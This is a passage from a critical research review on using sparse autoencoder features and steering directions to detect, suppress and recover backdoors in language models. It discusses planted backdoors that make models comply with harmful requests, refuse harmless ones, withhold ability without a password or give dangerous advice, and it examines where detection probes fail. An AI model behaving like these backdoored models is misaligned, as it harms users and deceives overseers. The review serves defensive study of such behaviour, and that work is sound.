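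Feature 11807 may represent the presence of a trigger, while something else determines which language the model uses. Other features in these SAEs are consistent with this. Feature 16568 in the same dictionary was active on every French triggered prompt, and its F1 was 0.655 for French and below 0.5 for German. In a larger dictionary of 131,072 features, feature 110799 detected both triggers, and feature 21403 detected only the German one. All four residual-stream SAEs at this layer had a feature that detected both triggers, as did one of the four attention SAEs, but none of the MLP SAEs did.

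Sharing also seems to increase with model size. Antoun and colleagues looked for features with an F1 of at least 0.8 for both triggers in SAEs trained on successive layers. They found such features in 13 of the 27 eligible layers of the 8B model and in none of the 10 in the 1B model. Attention heads follow the same trend. Lasnier and colleagues compared the top ten heads for each trigger and found three in common in the 1B model, five in the 8B and six in the 24B.

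Bouger and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they changed the model without using an SAE. Training the 8B model to ignore either language trigger also removed the backdoor for the other trigger. The two backdoors therefore appear to share part of their mechanism, whether or not feature 11807 captures it exactly.

Feature 11807 may simply respond to Latin-looking phrases in general. Both triggers consist of three Latin-looking words, and the controls contained no deliberate imitations of them. The invented triggers that Lasnier and colleagues used would have been a good test. If the feature were also active on those, its near-perfect F1 would reflect the choice of control text more than any specific response to the backdoor triggers.

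The steering result is also hard to interpret because Antoun and colleagues do not report which candidate produced French on 89% of clean prompts. If it was feature 11807, the shared signal leads to French by default when nothing specifies the language. If it was feature 16568, the switch may need a feature specific to French. Either way, feature 11807 is not sufficient for the German backdoor, because it was also among the German candidates and never produced German.

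### One feature or several

Ablating a whole set of candidates leaves open whether one feature does most of the work. Antoun and colleagues therefore also ablated the candidates one at a time and compared the largest single effect with that of the full set:

| Model, layer and training text | Language | Drop from full set | Drop from best single feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, layer 15, enriched | French | 79 points | 67 points |
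| 8B, layer 15, enriched | German | 92 points | 90 points |
| 8B, layer 15, usual mixture | French | 38 points | 23 points |
| 8B, layer 26, enriched | German | 73 points | 70 points |
| 8B, layer 26, usual mixture | French | 6 points | 20 points |
| 1B, layer 12, usual mixture | German | 86 points | 60 points |

In the enriched SAEs at layer 15, one feature accounts for nearly all of the effect on German and about 85% of the effect on French. This is about as close as the evidence comes to a backdoor that depends on a single feature. The study does not identify the feature, so it may not be the one that best detects the trigger.

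For French at layer 26, removing one feature had more effect than removing the whole set, which is odd. Some candidate features may work against the switch to French, so removing them as well could make French more likely. Chance may also contribute, since the single-feature figure is the best of up to ten attempts on the same 100 prompts.

### Control without detection

A feature's F1 did not reliably predict whether ablating it would change the model's behaviour. At layer 26 of the 8B model, no feature in the JumpReLU SAEs trained on the usual mixture had an F1 above 0.27 for German, yet ablating the candidates in one of these SAEs reduced German answers by 62 points. At layer 12 of the 1B model, the best F1 for German was 0.25, and ablation reduced German answers by up to 86 points. Keeping only features with a high F1 would have discarded all of these candidates.

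Steering with a feature can also produce the behaviour at a layer where no ablation stops it. At layer 8 of the 1B model, steering with one feature produced French on 98% of clean prompts, while the largest valid drop from ablation was 5 points. The model probably has an ordinary feature for writing French that produces French when added but is not how the trigger produces it.

Antoun and colleagues also trained a residual-stream SAE for each layer after the first. In the 1B model, ablation reduced French by at least 80 points at layers 2 to 8, and the largest drop for German was 68 points, at layer 11. In the 8B model, ablation worked across much of the first half of the network and in some later layers. Steering was much less successful. The best result for French was 54%, at layer 22 of the 8B model, and German never exceeded 1% in either model.

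Ablation succeeded in early layers, which supports the concern that the output-score filter from Arad and colleagues would discard features that carry a backdoor's signal.

The last layer has the opposite problem. The top French detector in the 8B model's layer-31 SAE was active on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of the tokens it was active on were triggers. It mostly promotes common French function words. Gradient times activation ranked it among the 20 most influential features on 92% of the prompts, but steering with it or either of the other two candidates produced French on at most 3% of clean prompts.

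Ablating all three candidates also failed. They may only reflect an earlier choice of French, or three features may have been too few to matter. Many features so close to the output probably promote different French words, so many would remain after removing three.

### SAEs trained without triggers

A developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know the trigger and so cannot add it to the SAE's training text. Antoun and colleagues approximated this by removing every trigger from that text. At layer 15 of the 8B model, the resulting SAEs still had fairly good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German. The test was only partly blind, because the researchers used thousands of triggered prompts to select the features.

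Steering with one residual-stream feature made the model write French on 91% of clean prompts, and steering with another made it write German on 93%. Since these SAEs had never been trained on a trigger, both are probably ordinary language features. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a feature belongs to a language-switching backdoor, because any feature for French might have the same effect.

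The German result also shows that the model can write German when steered towards it. This undermines Antoun and colleagues' explanation for why they could not induce German with the other SAEs. They suggest that the model lacks sufficient command of German, which made up less than 1% of its training text. The selection method probably missed the right features instead. Once an SAE has a feature for the trigger itself, that feature may replace the ordinary German one at the last trigger token, so the German feature no longer ranks as a candidate.

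These SAEs were less useful for stopping the backdoor. At layer 15, Antoun and colleagues could not test ablation because reconstruction alone destroyed the switch in the residual-stream SAEs that had the strong steering results. At layer 26, where the best F1 for French was only 0.17, ablation reduced French answers from 75% to 39% of triggered prompts and German ones from 92% to 39%, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

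### How much depends on the SAE

The results vary considerably between SAEs trained on the same activations. Only two of the four enriched residual-stream SAEs at layer 15 preserved the backdoor well enough for a valid ablation test, so the figures for that layer depend on those two. Ablation eliminated German in both. For French, the SAE with 32,768 features gave 89% from steering and 3% after ablation, while the one with 131,072 features gave 4% and 28%. The model was the same in both cases, so the larger SAE's weaker result must come from its dictionary or the features selected from it.

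The two invalid SAEs are the ones labelled L0 = 5. This number is probably a weight on the L0 penalty, although Antoun and colleagues call it a sparsity target. SAELens, the software library they used for training, takes such a weight for JumpReLU SAEs, and the directory names in *Gaperon Scope*, the collection ALMAnaCH released, list the value alongside other training settings. If the number is a weight, the SAEs labelled 5 have fewer active features than those with lower labels, which would explain their poor reconstruction. It would also explain how a model running on an SAE labelled 1 could still write coherent English, which would be difficult with only one active feature per token.

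The type of SAE also matters. Matryoshka SAEs trained on the enriched text detected both triggers perfectly at layer 15. Ablation there caused a 90-point drop for German, but at most a 6-point drop for French, compared with 79 for JumpReLU. At layer 26, the Matryoshka SAEs' best F1 was about 0.96 for each language, and ablation changed almost nothing. They had 10 or 100 active features per token, so they may have spread the French signal over more than the ten features the test removed. A failed ablation therefore may not mean that the detected signal is irrelevant to the model.

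Selecting the best result from many SAEs also inflates the figures somewhat. The steering rate is the highest of up to 40 combinations of feature and strength within each SAE, and then the highest across SAEs. The 95% confidence interval for French steering at layer 15, 81% to 94%, accounts only for the sampling of prompts, not for this selection. Effects of 80 or 90 points are too large to come from selection, but differences of a few points between sites or layers are not reliable.

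Antoun and colleagues also tried the 24B model, but SAE training did not converge reliably, so it is unclear whether the method works at that size. They ran preliminary tests on Apertus, another model family with a planted German trigger, but the released models did not switch reliably. So the evidence on controlling features comes from two sizes of one model family and two very similar triggers.

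The study measured only the language of the answers. It reports no general benchmarks for the ablated models and no ablations of comparison features from the residual stream. It also did not test whether a model with the French candidates removed could still translate into French or answer a French question. Since the triggers share attention heads with ordinary French and German, one would expect damage to appear first in tasks like these.

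## Whether different backdoors use the same features

The two triggers in the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model share their best detecting feature, but they are similar: each consists of three Latin-looking words and switches the output language. Mahmoud and colleagues claim more broadly that backdoors with different triggers and behaviours rely on the same small group of features, even when each backdoor is in a separate copy of the model. If they are right, defenders could plant their own backdoors, find the features involved, and suppress those features in a model with an unknown backdoor.

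### Seven backdoors, five features

Mahmoud and colleagues worked with seven backdoors:

- Jailbreak: the model complies with harmful requests.
- Watching: it answers with a fixed message, "WE ARE WATCHING YOU".
- Password-locking: it refuses to answer unless the prompt contains a password.
- Refusal: it refuses harmless requests.
- Country: it gives dangerous advice when the prompt names a certain country.
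- Sentiment-LoRA: it mislabels the sentiment of a sentence.
- Sentiment-BadEdit: it does the same, but the backdoor comes from editing the weights directly.

The researchers planted the first six backdoors with LoRA adapters. They tested six models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters. For each model, they used SAEs already published by others.

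They searched for shared features in Qwen3-8B, using Jailbreak, Watching and Password-locking as source backdoors. For each source, they calculated the activation shifts over 100 triggered prompts and kept the ten features that shifted most. Five features were in the top ten for at least two of the three sources: F3459, F25828, F33881, F40485 and F59906.

Chance would almost never produce this much overlap. The dictionary has about 65,000 features, so three random lists of ten would have on average 3 × 10 × 10 / 65,000 ≈ 0.005 matches between pairs of lists. Something other than chance must cause the overlap, but it may not be the backdoors.

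The choice of SAE makes different backdoors more likely to share features. The published SAEs were trained on activations from models without backdoors, so a backdoor that adds a new direction would show up only through features the SAEs had already learned, or not at all.

The five features are also specific to one model, because each model has its own SAE. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their results hold across six models, meaning that the same procedure works on each but uses different features.

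### Uneven control

Mahmoud and colleagues then steered the backdoored copies of Qwen3-8B with one feature at a time. The first number in each cell below is the percentage by which subtracting the feature reduced the attack success rate on triggered prompts. The second is the percentage of clean prompts on which adding the feature produced the behaviour.

| Feature | Jailbreak (source) | Watching (source) | Password-locking (source) | Refusal | Country | Sentiment-LoRA | Sentiment-BadEdit |
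|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F3459 | 98 / 58 | 100 / 1 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 1 | 14 / 78 | 0 / 89 | 22 / 10 |
| F25828 | 89 / 2 | 97 / 98 | 0 / 3 | 100 / 39 | 81 / 0 | 0 / 71 | 5 / 13 |
| F33881 | 98 / 44 | 8 / 1 | 0 / 94 | 44 / 11 | 79 / 13 | 96 / 76 | 42 / 30 |
| F40485 | 16 / 68 | 3 / 36 | 0 / 100 | 68 / 5 | 8 / 14 | 4 / 91 | 7 / 26 |
| F59906 | 56 / 72 | 100 / 47 | 0 / 83 | 30 / 3 | 65 / 29 | 0 / 65 | 3 / 11 |

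The strength of these effects varies widely. Subtracting F33881 cut the success of Sentiment-LoRA by 96%, Country by 79% and Refusal by 44%, but Watching by only 8%. Subtracting F3459 had no effect on Refusal, but adding it caused sentiment errors on 89% of clean prompts. If every backdoor depended on the same features, removing those features should stop all of them. No single feature did that, and Mahmoud and colleagues do not report subtracting all five at once while the model runs.

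In just 4 of the 35 combinations, a feature both cut the attack's success by at least half and produced the behaviour on at least half of the clean prompts. Three of those four involve backdoors that the researchers had used to find the features.

The sentiment results are probably less impressive than they look. Adding any of the five features caused Sentiment-LoRA errors on at least 65% of clean prompts, but the task has only two labels, so steering the model to always give the same label could score highly without any connection to the backdoor. Watching is a better test of induction because a damaged model would not write the exact Watching message by accident. Adding F25828 produced it on 98% of clean prompts.

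The Country backdoor is also less independent of the sources than it appears in the table. Mahmoud and colleagues note that the copy with this backdoor complied with harmful requests much as the Jailbreak copy did, although they had not trained it to. They also used the same harmful prompts to search for features in both copies.

The paper reports neither steering with unrelated features nor the steering strengths. The five features are a partial control for one another, since subtracting F25828 eliminated the Refusal backdoor while subtracting F3459 left it intact. If the two interventions were of similar size, general damage to the model is a less likely explanation for the loss of the backdoor.

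### Two simpler directions

If backdoors share a mechanism, it should also be visible without an SAE. Mahmoud and colleagues tested this with two single directions in the residual stream. The mean-difference direction comes from one source backdoor:

v = average activation on triggered prompts − average activation on clean prompts

The other direction, a "defection probe", requires no triggered prompts. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic designed it for the sleeper-agent models. In its simplest version, they recorded the model's activations after the answers "no" and "yes" to the question "Are you a helpful AI?" and subtracted the "yes" activation from the "no" activation. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at its last token onto this direction. Built from just these two texts, the probe had an AUROC of 99.3% for identifying prompts that would trigger insecure code.

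The probe seemed to respond more to the coming misbehaviour than to the trigger. It separated coding questions dated 2024 from those dated 2023, but barely separated the two years on other questions, which the model answers normally in either year. In Claude 2 without backdoor training, it did not separate the years on either kind of question.

Mahmoud and colleagues built their own version from 50 yes/no questions, including whether the model is waiting for a trigger. They steered with both directions in the same way as with the features. The table gives averages over six backdoors, leaving out Password-locking, for which they report no figures for these two directions:

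| Direction | Average suppression | Average induction |
|---|---|---|
| F25828 | 62% | 37% |
| F33881 | 61% | 29% |
| F59906 | 42% | 38% |
| F3459 | 39% | 40% |
| F40485 | 18% | 40% |
| Mean difference | 43% | 61% |
| Defection probe | 18% | 73% |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that SAE features suppress and induce backdoors more strongly than the mean-difference direction does. This is true if one picks the best of the five features for each backdoor, but a defender who doesn't know the backdoor can't do that. Individually, two of the features suppress backdoors better than the mean-difference direction, and none induces them as well. The mean-difference direction also passes the 50% mark for both suppression and induction on two backdoors, Jailbreak and Watching, while no single feature does so on more than one.

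The sentiment task accounts for much of the defection probe's high average. Adding the probe's direction caused errors on 100% of clean prompts for both sentiment backdoors, but subtracting it reduced the backdoors' success by less than 4%. The direction was built from questions about honesty and malice, which have no obvious link to sentiment labels, and this is another reason to distrust induction on this task.

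### Detecting triggered prompts

Shared features might also be useful for detecting when an unknown backdoor is active. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues trained a small classifier to separate triggered from clean prompts using the ten features that shifted most in the Jailbreak copy. They then applied it without retraining to copies with other backdoors, using 100 triggered prompts per backdoor and the same prompts with the trigger removed.

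The average AUROC ranged from 0.60 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.81 for Gemma-3-12B, where 0.5 is chance. These averages slightly overstate transfer because they include Jailbreak itself, leave out Sentiment-BadEdit (0.52), and use whichever of two types of classifier did better on each model. For the unseen LoRA backdoors alone, the averages range from 0.56 to 0.79.

The averages also hide large differences between backdoors. In Llama, the classifier scored 0.98 on Password-locking but 0.29 on Refusal and 0.36 on Sentiment-LoRA. A score well below 0.5 means the classifier tends to rank clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones. The features carry information about the trigger in those cases, but a defender would not know to reverse the scores.

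The mean-difference direction averaged between 0.47 and 0.67, and two versions of the defection probe averaged between 0.40 and 0.74. These averages are far below the 99% that MacDiarmid and colleagues reported. This may be partly because mislabelling a sentence or printing a fixed message has little to do with the probe's questions about harm and deception. On Qwen3-8B, the probe scored much higher on Jailbreak (0.84) and Country (0.82) than on Watching (0.44).

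Mahmoud and colleagues also report a "best SAE" feature, which averaged 0.70 to 0.87 and beat the classifier on five of the six models. They give a separate score for each backdoor but no rule for choosing the feature. If they chose the feature that best separated the test prompts, the result is not a test of transfer, because that choice requires knowing the trigger.

Picking the best result afterwards can greatly raise the reported score. MacDiarmid and colleagues tried 1,000 random directions on their sleeper agent, and although most performed poorly, the best reached an AUROC of 95.3%. The classifier's scores are therefore the fairer measure of how well detection transfers.

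Even those scores may partly reflect the text of the triggers. Each clean prompt was a triggered prompt with the trigger deleted, so a feature that responds to odd inserted text would help the classifier detect many backdoors without representing any of them. Running the classifier on the clean model with the same prompts would settle this. If it still separated triggered prompts from clean ones, it would be detecting the text. MacDiarmid and colleagues ran that check on their probe, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not report one for their classifier.

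### Backdoors that do not fit

Unlike most backdoor triggers, the password in a password-locked model restores normal behaviour. Subtracting the features on prompts with the password had no effect, but adding four of the five features to prompts without it unlocked the model 83% to 100% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues infer that the features control whether the model complies, rather than whether it does harm.

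This explanation fits some of the other results. The four features that unlock the model also produced harmful compliance on 44% to 72% of clean prompts in the Jailbreak copy, while F25828 did almost nothing in either case. The explanation doesn't fit the refusal result, because subtracting a compliance feature should make a model refuse more, but subtracting F40485 cut refusals by 68%.

Password-locking is also an odd choice of source backdoor, because the search used triggered prompts, and both the clean and the backdoored model answer normally when the password is present. The features that shifted on those prompts therefore cannot reflect a switch into bad behaviour. They might represent the password being accepted or be side effects of fine-tuning.

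The features also had weaker effects on Sentiment-BadEdit. F33881 reduced its success by 42%, no other feature reduced it by more than 22%, and detection was close to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that directly editing weights creates a backdoor that only partly overlaps with the shared features. They tested only one such backdoor, so the difference may be specific to it.

The clearest exception is the inductive backdoor, which Betley, Cocola and colleagues described in *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025). The model learns a broad association from narrow examples and applies it to questions unlike any in its training. In the version Mahmoud and colleagues reproduced on Qwen3-8B, training examples dated 2027 concern Israeli food, while those dated 2024 to 2026 feature dishes from other countries. The model then favours Israel on unrelated topics when the prompt is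 dated 2027, for example by naming Mossad as the world's best intelligence agency.

The five shared features were not strongly active in this model, and steering with them did not reliably stop the bias. Mahmoud and colleagues then looked at the features most active in this model. Only two of these consistently controlled the bias, and both responded to Hebrew text and Israel-related topics.

They conclude that the shared features switch the model between modes of behaviour, and that inductive backdoors belong to a different class because they attach a narrow bias to a topic. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. Testing it would require predicting which new backdoors use the shared features before measuring them. If the explanation is right, a defender who suppressed only the shared features would miss inductive backdoors.

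### What else could cause the overlap

Fine-tuning itself can also shift activations, and Mahmoud and colleagues compared each backdoored copy only with the original model. Watching and Password-locking came from the same instruction dataset, and the researchers searched for both backdoors' features with prompts from the same set of maths problems. They do not report which sources each shared feature came from, so some or all of the five may come from this pair.

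Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can shift activations even on unrelated text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 fine-tuned models, which had learned things such as false facts, bad advice or a secret word. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between each fine-tuned model and its original over the first five tokens of 10,000 random documents. Adding this difference to a model's activations made it write text resembling its fine-tuning data. For example, when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, a model trained on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

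Successful steering does not rule out this explanation either. When the same researchers removed the shift, the models did worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text, so subtracting a feature that any fine-tuning strengthens might weaken a backdoor too. Mixing unrelated data into the training set mostly removed the effect, so it may be weaker in backdoored models also trained on many varied clean examples.

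Ranking features by the size of their shift may add to the problem. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that many SAE features are active very often and represent real directions that the model uses. If such a feature has an average activation of 50 and fine-tuning raises it by 10%, its shift of 5 would outrank that of a backdoor feature that goes from 0 to 4. The same frequently active features could then rank near the top for every backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues do not report how often the five shared features are active on ordinary text, which would help show whether this happened.

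A partial check requires no further training. One can measure the same shift on clean prompts and subtract it:

trigger-specific shift = shift on triggered prompts − shift on clean prompts

Zeng and colleagues followed this logic when they ran clean and poisoned models on prompts with and without the trigger. Feature 837 had an average activation of 2.8 in the clean model on both kinds of prompt. In the poisoned model, its average was 9.5 on clean prompts and 9.8 on triggered ones. If features were ranked by how much their activation on triggered prompts shifts between the two models, feature 837 would score 7.0, but only 0.3 of that depends on the trigger. The backdoor-specific Gemma feature described earlier would keep nearly all of its shift if the shift on clean prompts were subtracted.

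The check is incomplete because a model may learn to treat the trigger's text as special simply from seeing it often in training. A full control, like the one Petrowitsch and colleagues used, would train a second copy of the model for each backdoor to give normal answers to the same triggered prompts. If the five features still stood out when the backdoored copies were compared with these controls, fine-tuning alone could not explain them. If the same five features also shifted in the controls relative to the original model, the overlap would be weak evidence about backdoors.

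*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the source of the method that Mahmoud and colleagues adapted, used a similar control. It compared models fine-tuned on incorrect advice with models fine-tuned on correct advice in the same fields. The shift in one feature, which is active on toxic speech by fictional characters, separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Both groups were fine-tuned, so fine-tuning alone cannot explain this result.

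### Sharing in other experiments

The strongest evidence that backdoors can share a mechanism comes from removal experiments by Bouger and colleagues, which did not use an SAE. Besides studying Gaperon, they planted eight backdoors together in models from the Llama and Qwen families, then removed one at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switches the output to German also suppressed the one that switches it to French, as did removing either of two backdoors that change letter case. Further training on text without triggers did not suppress the French backdoor, so the model was not simply forgetting its backdoors.

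Sharing was limited here too. Two of the eight backdoors made the model write a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB", and they stayed almost as strong when the researchers removed backdoors of other kinds. In the steering results, by contrast, a feature that suppressed Refusal and Country also suppressed Watching, which prints a fixed message too.

Bouger and colleagues also measured how each removal changed the activations of the model's attention heads and MLPs. Removals that changed them in nearly the same way as removing the French backdoor directly also tended to suppress that backdoor. Across all the backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B, the difference between these activation changes had an average rank correlation of 0.93 with the backdoor's remaining success rate. This suggests that some backdoors depend on shared components, but it does not identify them.

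All eight of Bouger and colleagues' triggers consisted of three unusual words, so the model may have learned to ignore that format in general, as they acknowledge. They also trained the backdoors into one model at the same time, which could encourage the backdoors to share features. Mahmoud and colleagues used separately trained copies and more varied triggers, so their design would be the better test of whether unrelated backdoors use the same features if they added the missing controls.

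Whether backdoors appear to share features can also depend on which layer researchers examine. In *Backdoor Collapse*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) added two backdoors to a Qwen2.5-7B model that already had one. In the final layer, prompts with any of the three triggers clustered together, away from normal prompts. At layer 17, the two new backdoors showed no such simple pattern. They attribute the clustering to the new backdoors overwriting the old one's answer, so that all three triggers led to similar responses. Similar activations near the output may therefore reflect similar answers rather than a common mechanism.

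Zeng and colleagues provide some evidence against a single mechanism. They took the 60 features that contributed most to each of six backdoors in a Gemma news classifier and sorted them by their activity. For the three backdoors trained on poisoned examples with false labels, 91 of 180 features were strongly active only in the poisoned model on triggered prompts. For the three whose poisoned examples kept their correct labels, only 38 of 180 were, and 74 mixed normal and backdoor-related activity. Two defences that worked well against the first kind of backdoor had almost no effect on the second, and another defence showed the opposite pattern. Zeng and colleagues did not check whether individual features recur across backdoors, but the contrast suggests that how an attacker poisons the data affects how separable the backdoor is from normal computation.

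Antoun and colleagues likewise found partial sharing between the two language triggers in Gaperon 8B. The sets of features that detected each trigger well overlapped by 37% on average. Since even two backdoors this similar have features of their own, a defender who knows only the shared features may be able to weaken an unknown backdoor but cannot count on stopping it.

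## Finding the features when the trigger is unknown

Almost every search described so far began with triggered prompts. Activation shifts, F1 scores and gradient times activation all depend on them, because a feature that represents the trigger is inactive on other text. Even when Antoun and colleagues kept the triggers out of their SAEs' training text, they needed thousands of triggered prompts to pick out the right features afterwards. An auditor checking a model that someone else trained usually has no such prompts. The methods that remain depend on what else the auditor has:

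| The auditor has | What is still possible | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect model and the clean model | Comparing their weights, outputs or activations on ordinary text | A well-hidden backdoor changes little on ordinary text |
| The suspect model and a description of the bad behaviour | Working back from the behaviour to features that would produce it | Features unrelated to the trigger can also produce the behaviour |
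| The suspect model only | Getting the model to reproduce its training data, or trying features taken from other backdoors | Nothing indicates which features or outputs matter |

Having the clean model helps less than one might expect. The difference SAEs in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* isolated a backdoor, but Kumar chose the SAEs' best features using prompts that contained the trigger.

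### Working back from a known behaviour

An auditor may be able to guess what a backdoor would do, such as insert vulnerabilities into code, without knowing what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the trigger from the behaviour alone. They looked only for triggers that have a meaning, such as a topic, because they considered these closer to misbehaviour that could arise without an attacker.

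Their simplest method, SAE attribution, starts with clean prompts and a target answer y, which is the text the backdoor produces. For each prompt, it calculates how a small change in the activations would affect the model's loss on y, which falls as y becomes more likely. Averaging this gradient over the tokens of the user's message and over all prompts gives a vector g. The score of feature j is then

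score_j = d_j · g

A strongly negative score means that adding a little of the feature's direction would make the target answer more likely. Despite its name, the method doesn't multiply the gradient by the feature's activation, so it can be used on clean prompts, where the trigger's feature is inactive and the product would be zero.

The gradient only describes very small changes. The researchers' other methods learn a vector large enough to produce the behaviour. They build on MELBO, a 2024 technique that looks for a vector of fixed length which, when added at an early layer, changes the activations at a later layer as much as possible. MELBO needs no description of the behaviour. Qin and colleagues added a version that uses the target answer and searches over combinations of SAE features:

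minimise L(v) + λ Σ |v_j|

Here v_j is the amount of feature j to add, so the full steering vector is Σ v_j d_j. L(v) is the average loss on the target answer when the researchers add this vector on clean prompts, and the second term keeps the number of features small. They also tried a version that can use any direction in the residual stream, then looked for the SAE features most similar to the resulting vector.

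They planted three backdoors in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, each with a fixed answer. They trained only the second half of the layers, so that SAEs already published for the original model would still fit the activations in the first half. The last two columns give the share of 100 held-out prompts that produced the answer:

| Trigger | Fixed answer | Triggered | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Refuses because it dislikes fruit | 91% | 1% |
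| Fruit and snow sports together | Says that snow and fruit don't mix | 96% | 1% |
| Astrology in prophetic language | Tells the user not to rely on pseudoscience | 91% | 0% |

The versions of MELBO that don't use the behaviour failed on the fruit backdoor, the simplest of the three, and the researchers dropped them. SAE attribution worked, and its top two features concerned fruit and agricultural harvests. It still worked when the researchers shortened the target to "I won't answer", which doesn't mention fruit.

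On the two-part trigger, SAE attribution found features for snow but not for fruit. The fruit features appeared when the researchers switched to prompts about snow. The learned combination of features found both parts in one step, with snow and fruit features among its top three. This makes sense because the backdoor needs both parts, and the gradient scores each feature separately while the learned combination can add several at once.

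For the astrology backdoor, Hua designed the trigger and gave the model to Qin, who knew only the fixed answer. After some tuning, the learned combination gave Qin eight candidate features. One was labeled "astrological signs" and another mentioned divine guidance, but the list also included genetic conditions, email and the word "usher". Qin generated prompts that combined these themes, checked which ones produced the answer, and found the correct trigger, astrology with language of divination. According to Hua, getting from the labels to a working prompt took about ten minutes. SAE attribution later ranked similar features in its top five, so the simpler method would probably have been enough.

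The test was blind, but the answer strongly hints at the trigger. Someone who knows that a model warns against pseudoscience might try astrology early on without any SAE, and the researchers don't report how well guessing from the answer alone would have worked. Hua describes one attempt with a less obvious link between trigger and answer, in which prompts about working from home with slow wifi made the model give vague advice. The prompts Qin found that produced this advice were instead complaints about a stressful job in finance. The researchers mostly disregarded this result because the model's training had not gone as planned. An auditor could still tell from such a prompt that something is wrong, but would start searching for the trigger's features from the wrong concept.

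The methods failed in settings closer to real misbehaviour. In one, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on invented documents that warned people with a peanut allergy not to eat bananas. They then tried to recover "peanut" from the model's warning about bananas. SAE attribution found features for food safety, gluten, thunderstorms and programming syntax, but none for peanuts. The learned combinations did make the model warn about bananas, but none of the four attempts produced an identifiable peanut feature.

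They also tested the unmodified Llama model, treating a fact as if it were a backdoor. The target answer to requests to name two moons was "Phobos and Deimos", and the hidden concept was Mars. SAE attribution found a Mars-related feature in the top ten at only one of three layers, alongside features for punishment, clothing and biblical characters. The learned combinations made the model name the two moons without using any recognisable Mars feature. A similar test on Descartes and "I think, therefore I am" also failed.

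Qin and colleagues don't know whether realistic behaviours are inherently harder to trace or their methods are too weak. The fixed target sentence may differ from what the model would naturally write. Fine-tuning on the banana documents changed every layer, which may have made the published SAEs less suitable, although this cannot explain the failure on the unmodified model. The methods also assume that a few trigger-related features are the best way to produce the answer.

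That assumption seems the weakest point. The search only has to make "Phobos and Deimos" likely, and a direction that directly promotes those words would do that without involving Mars. The Gaperon models showed the same problem, since ordinary French features could make them write French without being part of the backdoor. The search finds features that are sufficient for the behaviour, but an auditor needs the necessary ones to ablate the backdoor.

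### Misbehaviour that needs no trigger

OpenAI researchers have had more success with fine-tuned misbehaviour that appears on ordinary prompts. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, described earlier, they ranked features by their rise in activation and steered with each of the top 1,000 at the same strength. To bring out the misbehaviour, they used 44 questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. For the 40 features with the largest effect, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of the answers were incoherent. Without this limit, a feature could seem influential only because it disrupts the model. Steering with any of the ten features they finally selected made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

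The most influential feature, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to toxic speech by fictional characters. It is also active on jailbreak prompts that tell the model to play an unrestricted character, and separates these from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96. A feature can reveal a change before the model's behaviour does. The activation of "toxic persona" increased when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. The test detected misalignment only when bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data.

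These results relied on prompts that bring out the misbehaviour, so the researchers also ranked features without them, using activation shifts on 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th and three sarcasm features ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, but two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor could find the four most influential features by reading descriptions of the top 100, but would still need a test for the misbehaviour to confirm that these features control it.

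The features with the largest shifts need not cause the behaviour, and calculating the shift requires a second model. To avoid both problems, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used only the misaligned model. They collected prompts to which it sometimes responded well and sometimes badly. For each completion, they estimated how much feature j contributed at token t of the prompt:

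attribution = −(g_t · d_j) × ((a_t − ā) · d_j)

Here a_t is the activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g_t is the gradient of the loss on the completion. The formula is gradient times activation, with the average instead of zero as the baseline. A positive value means that the feature made the completion more likely. Dupre la Tour and Mossing averaged these values over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the average for the good completion from the average for the bad one, which cancels whatever the two have in common.

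They tested the method on two models. One was fine-tuned on inaccurate health information (35 pairs of completions), and the other sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). In both cases, the top 100 features by attribution included more that could steer the behaviour than the top 100 by activation shift, and their average effect was larger. The same feature, which is active on emotionally charged political writing, ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%.

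Features whose activation falls can matter too. Dupre la Tour examined the 1,000 features that fine-tuning on bad advice had weakened most in a related OpenAI post from December 2025, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*. Restoring the feature with the largest fall brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. This feature is most active where the assistant's reply begins. Many of the features that restored good behaviour caused little misalignment when subtracted from the original model.

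Only some of these steps would work on a model with a trigger. The misaligned models misbehaved on ordinary questions, so the researchers could measure feature activations during the misbehavior. A backdoored model would answer the same questions normally, so the activation shift would mostly reflect side effects of fine-tuning. Ranking features on the fine-tuning data would still work, because that data contains the trigger, but an auditor who has the data might find the trigger by reading it.

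The attribution method has a different problem. It needs both good and bad completions of the same prompt, but a reliable backdoor gives almost only good completions without the trigger and almost only bad ones with it. An auditor could supply a bad completion for a clean prompt, but the trigger's feature would be no more active there than on average text, so (a_t − ā) · d_j would be close to zero. Dupre la Tour and Mossing similarly note that the gradient used by Qin and colleagues shows which features could produce a completion, whereas attribution shows which ones did. A partial trigger that works only some of the time might produce both kinds of completion.

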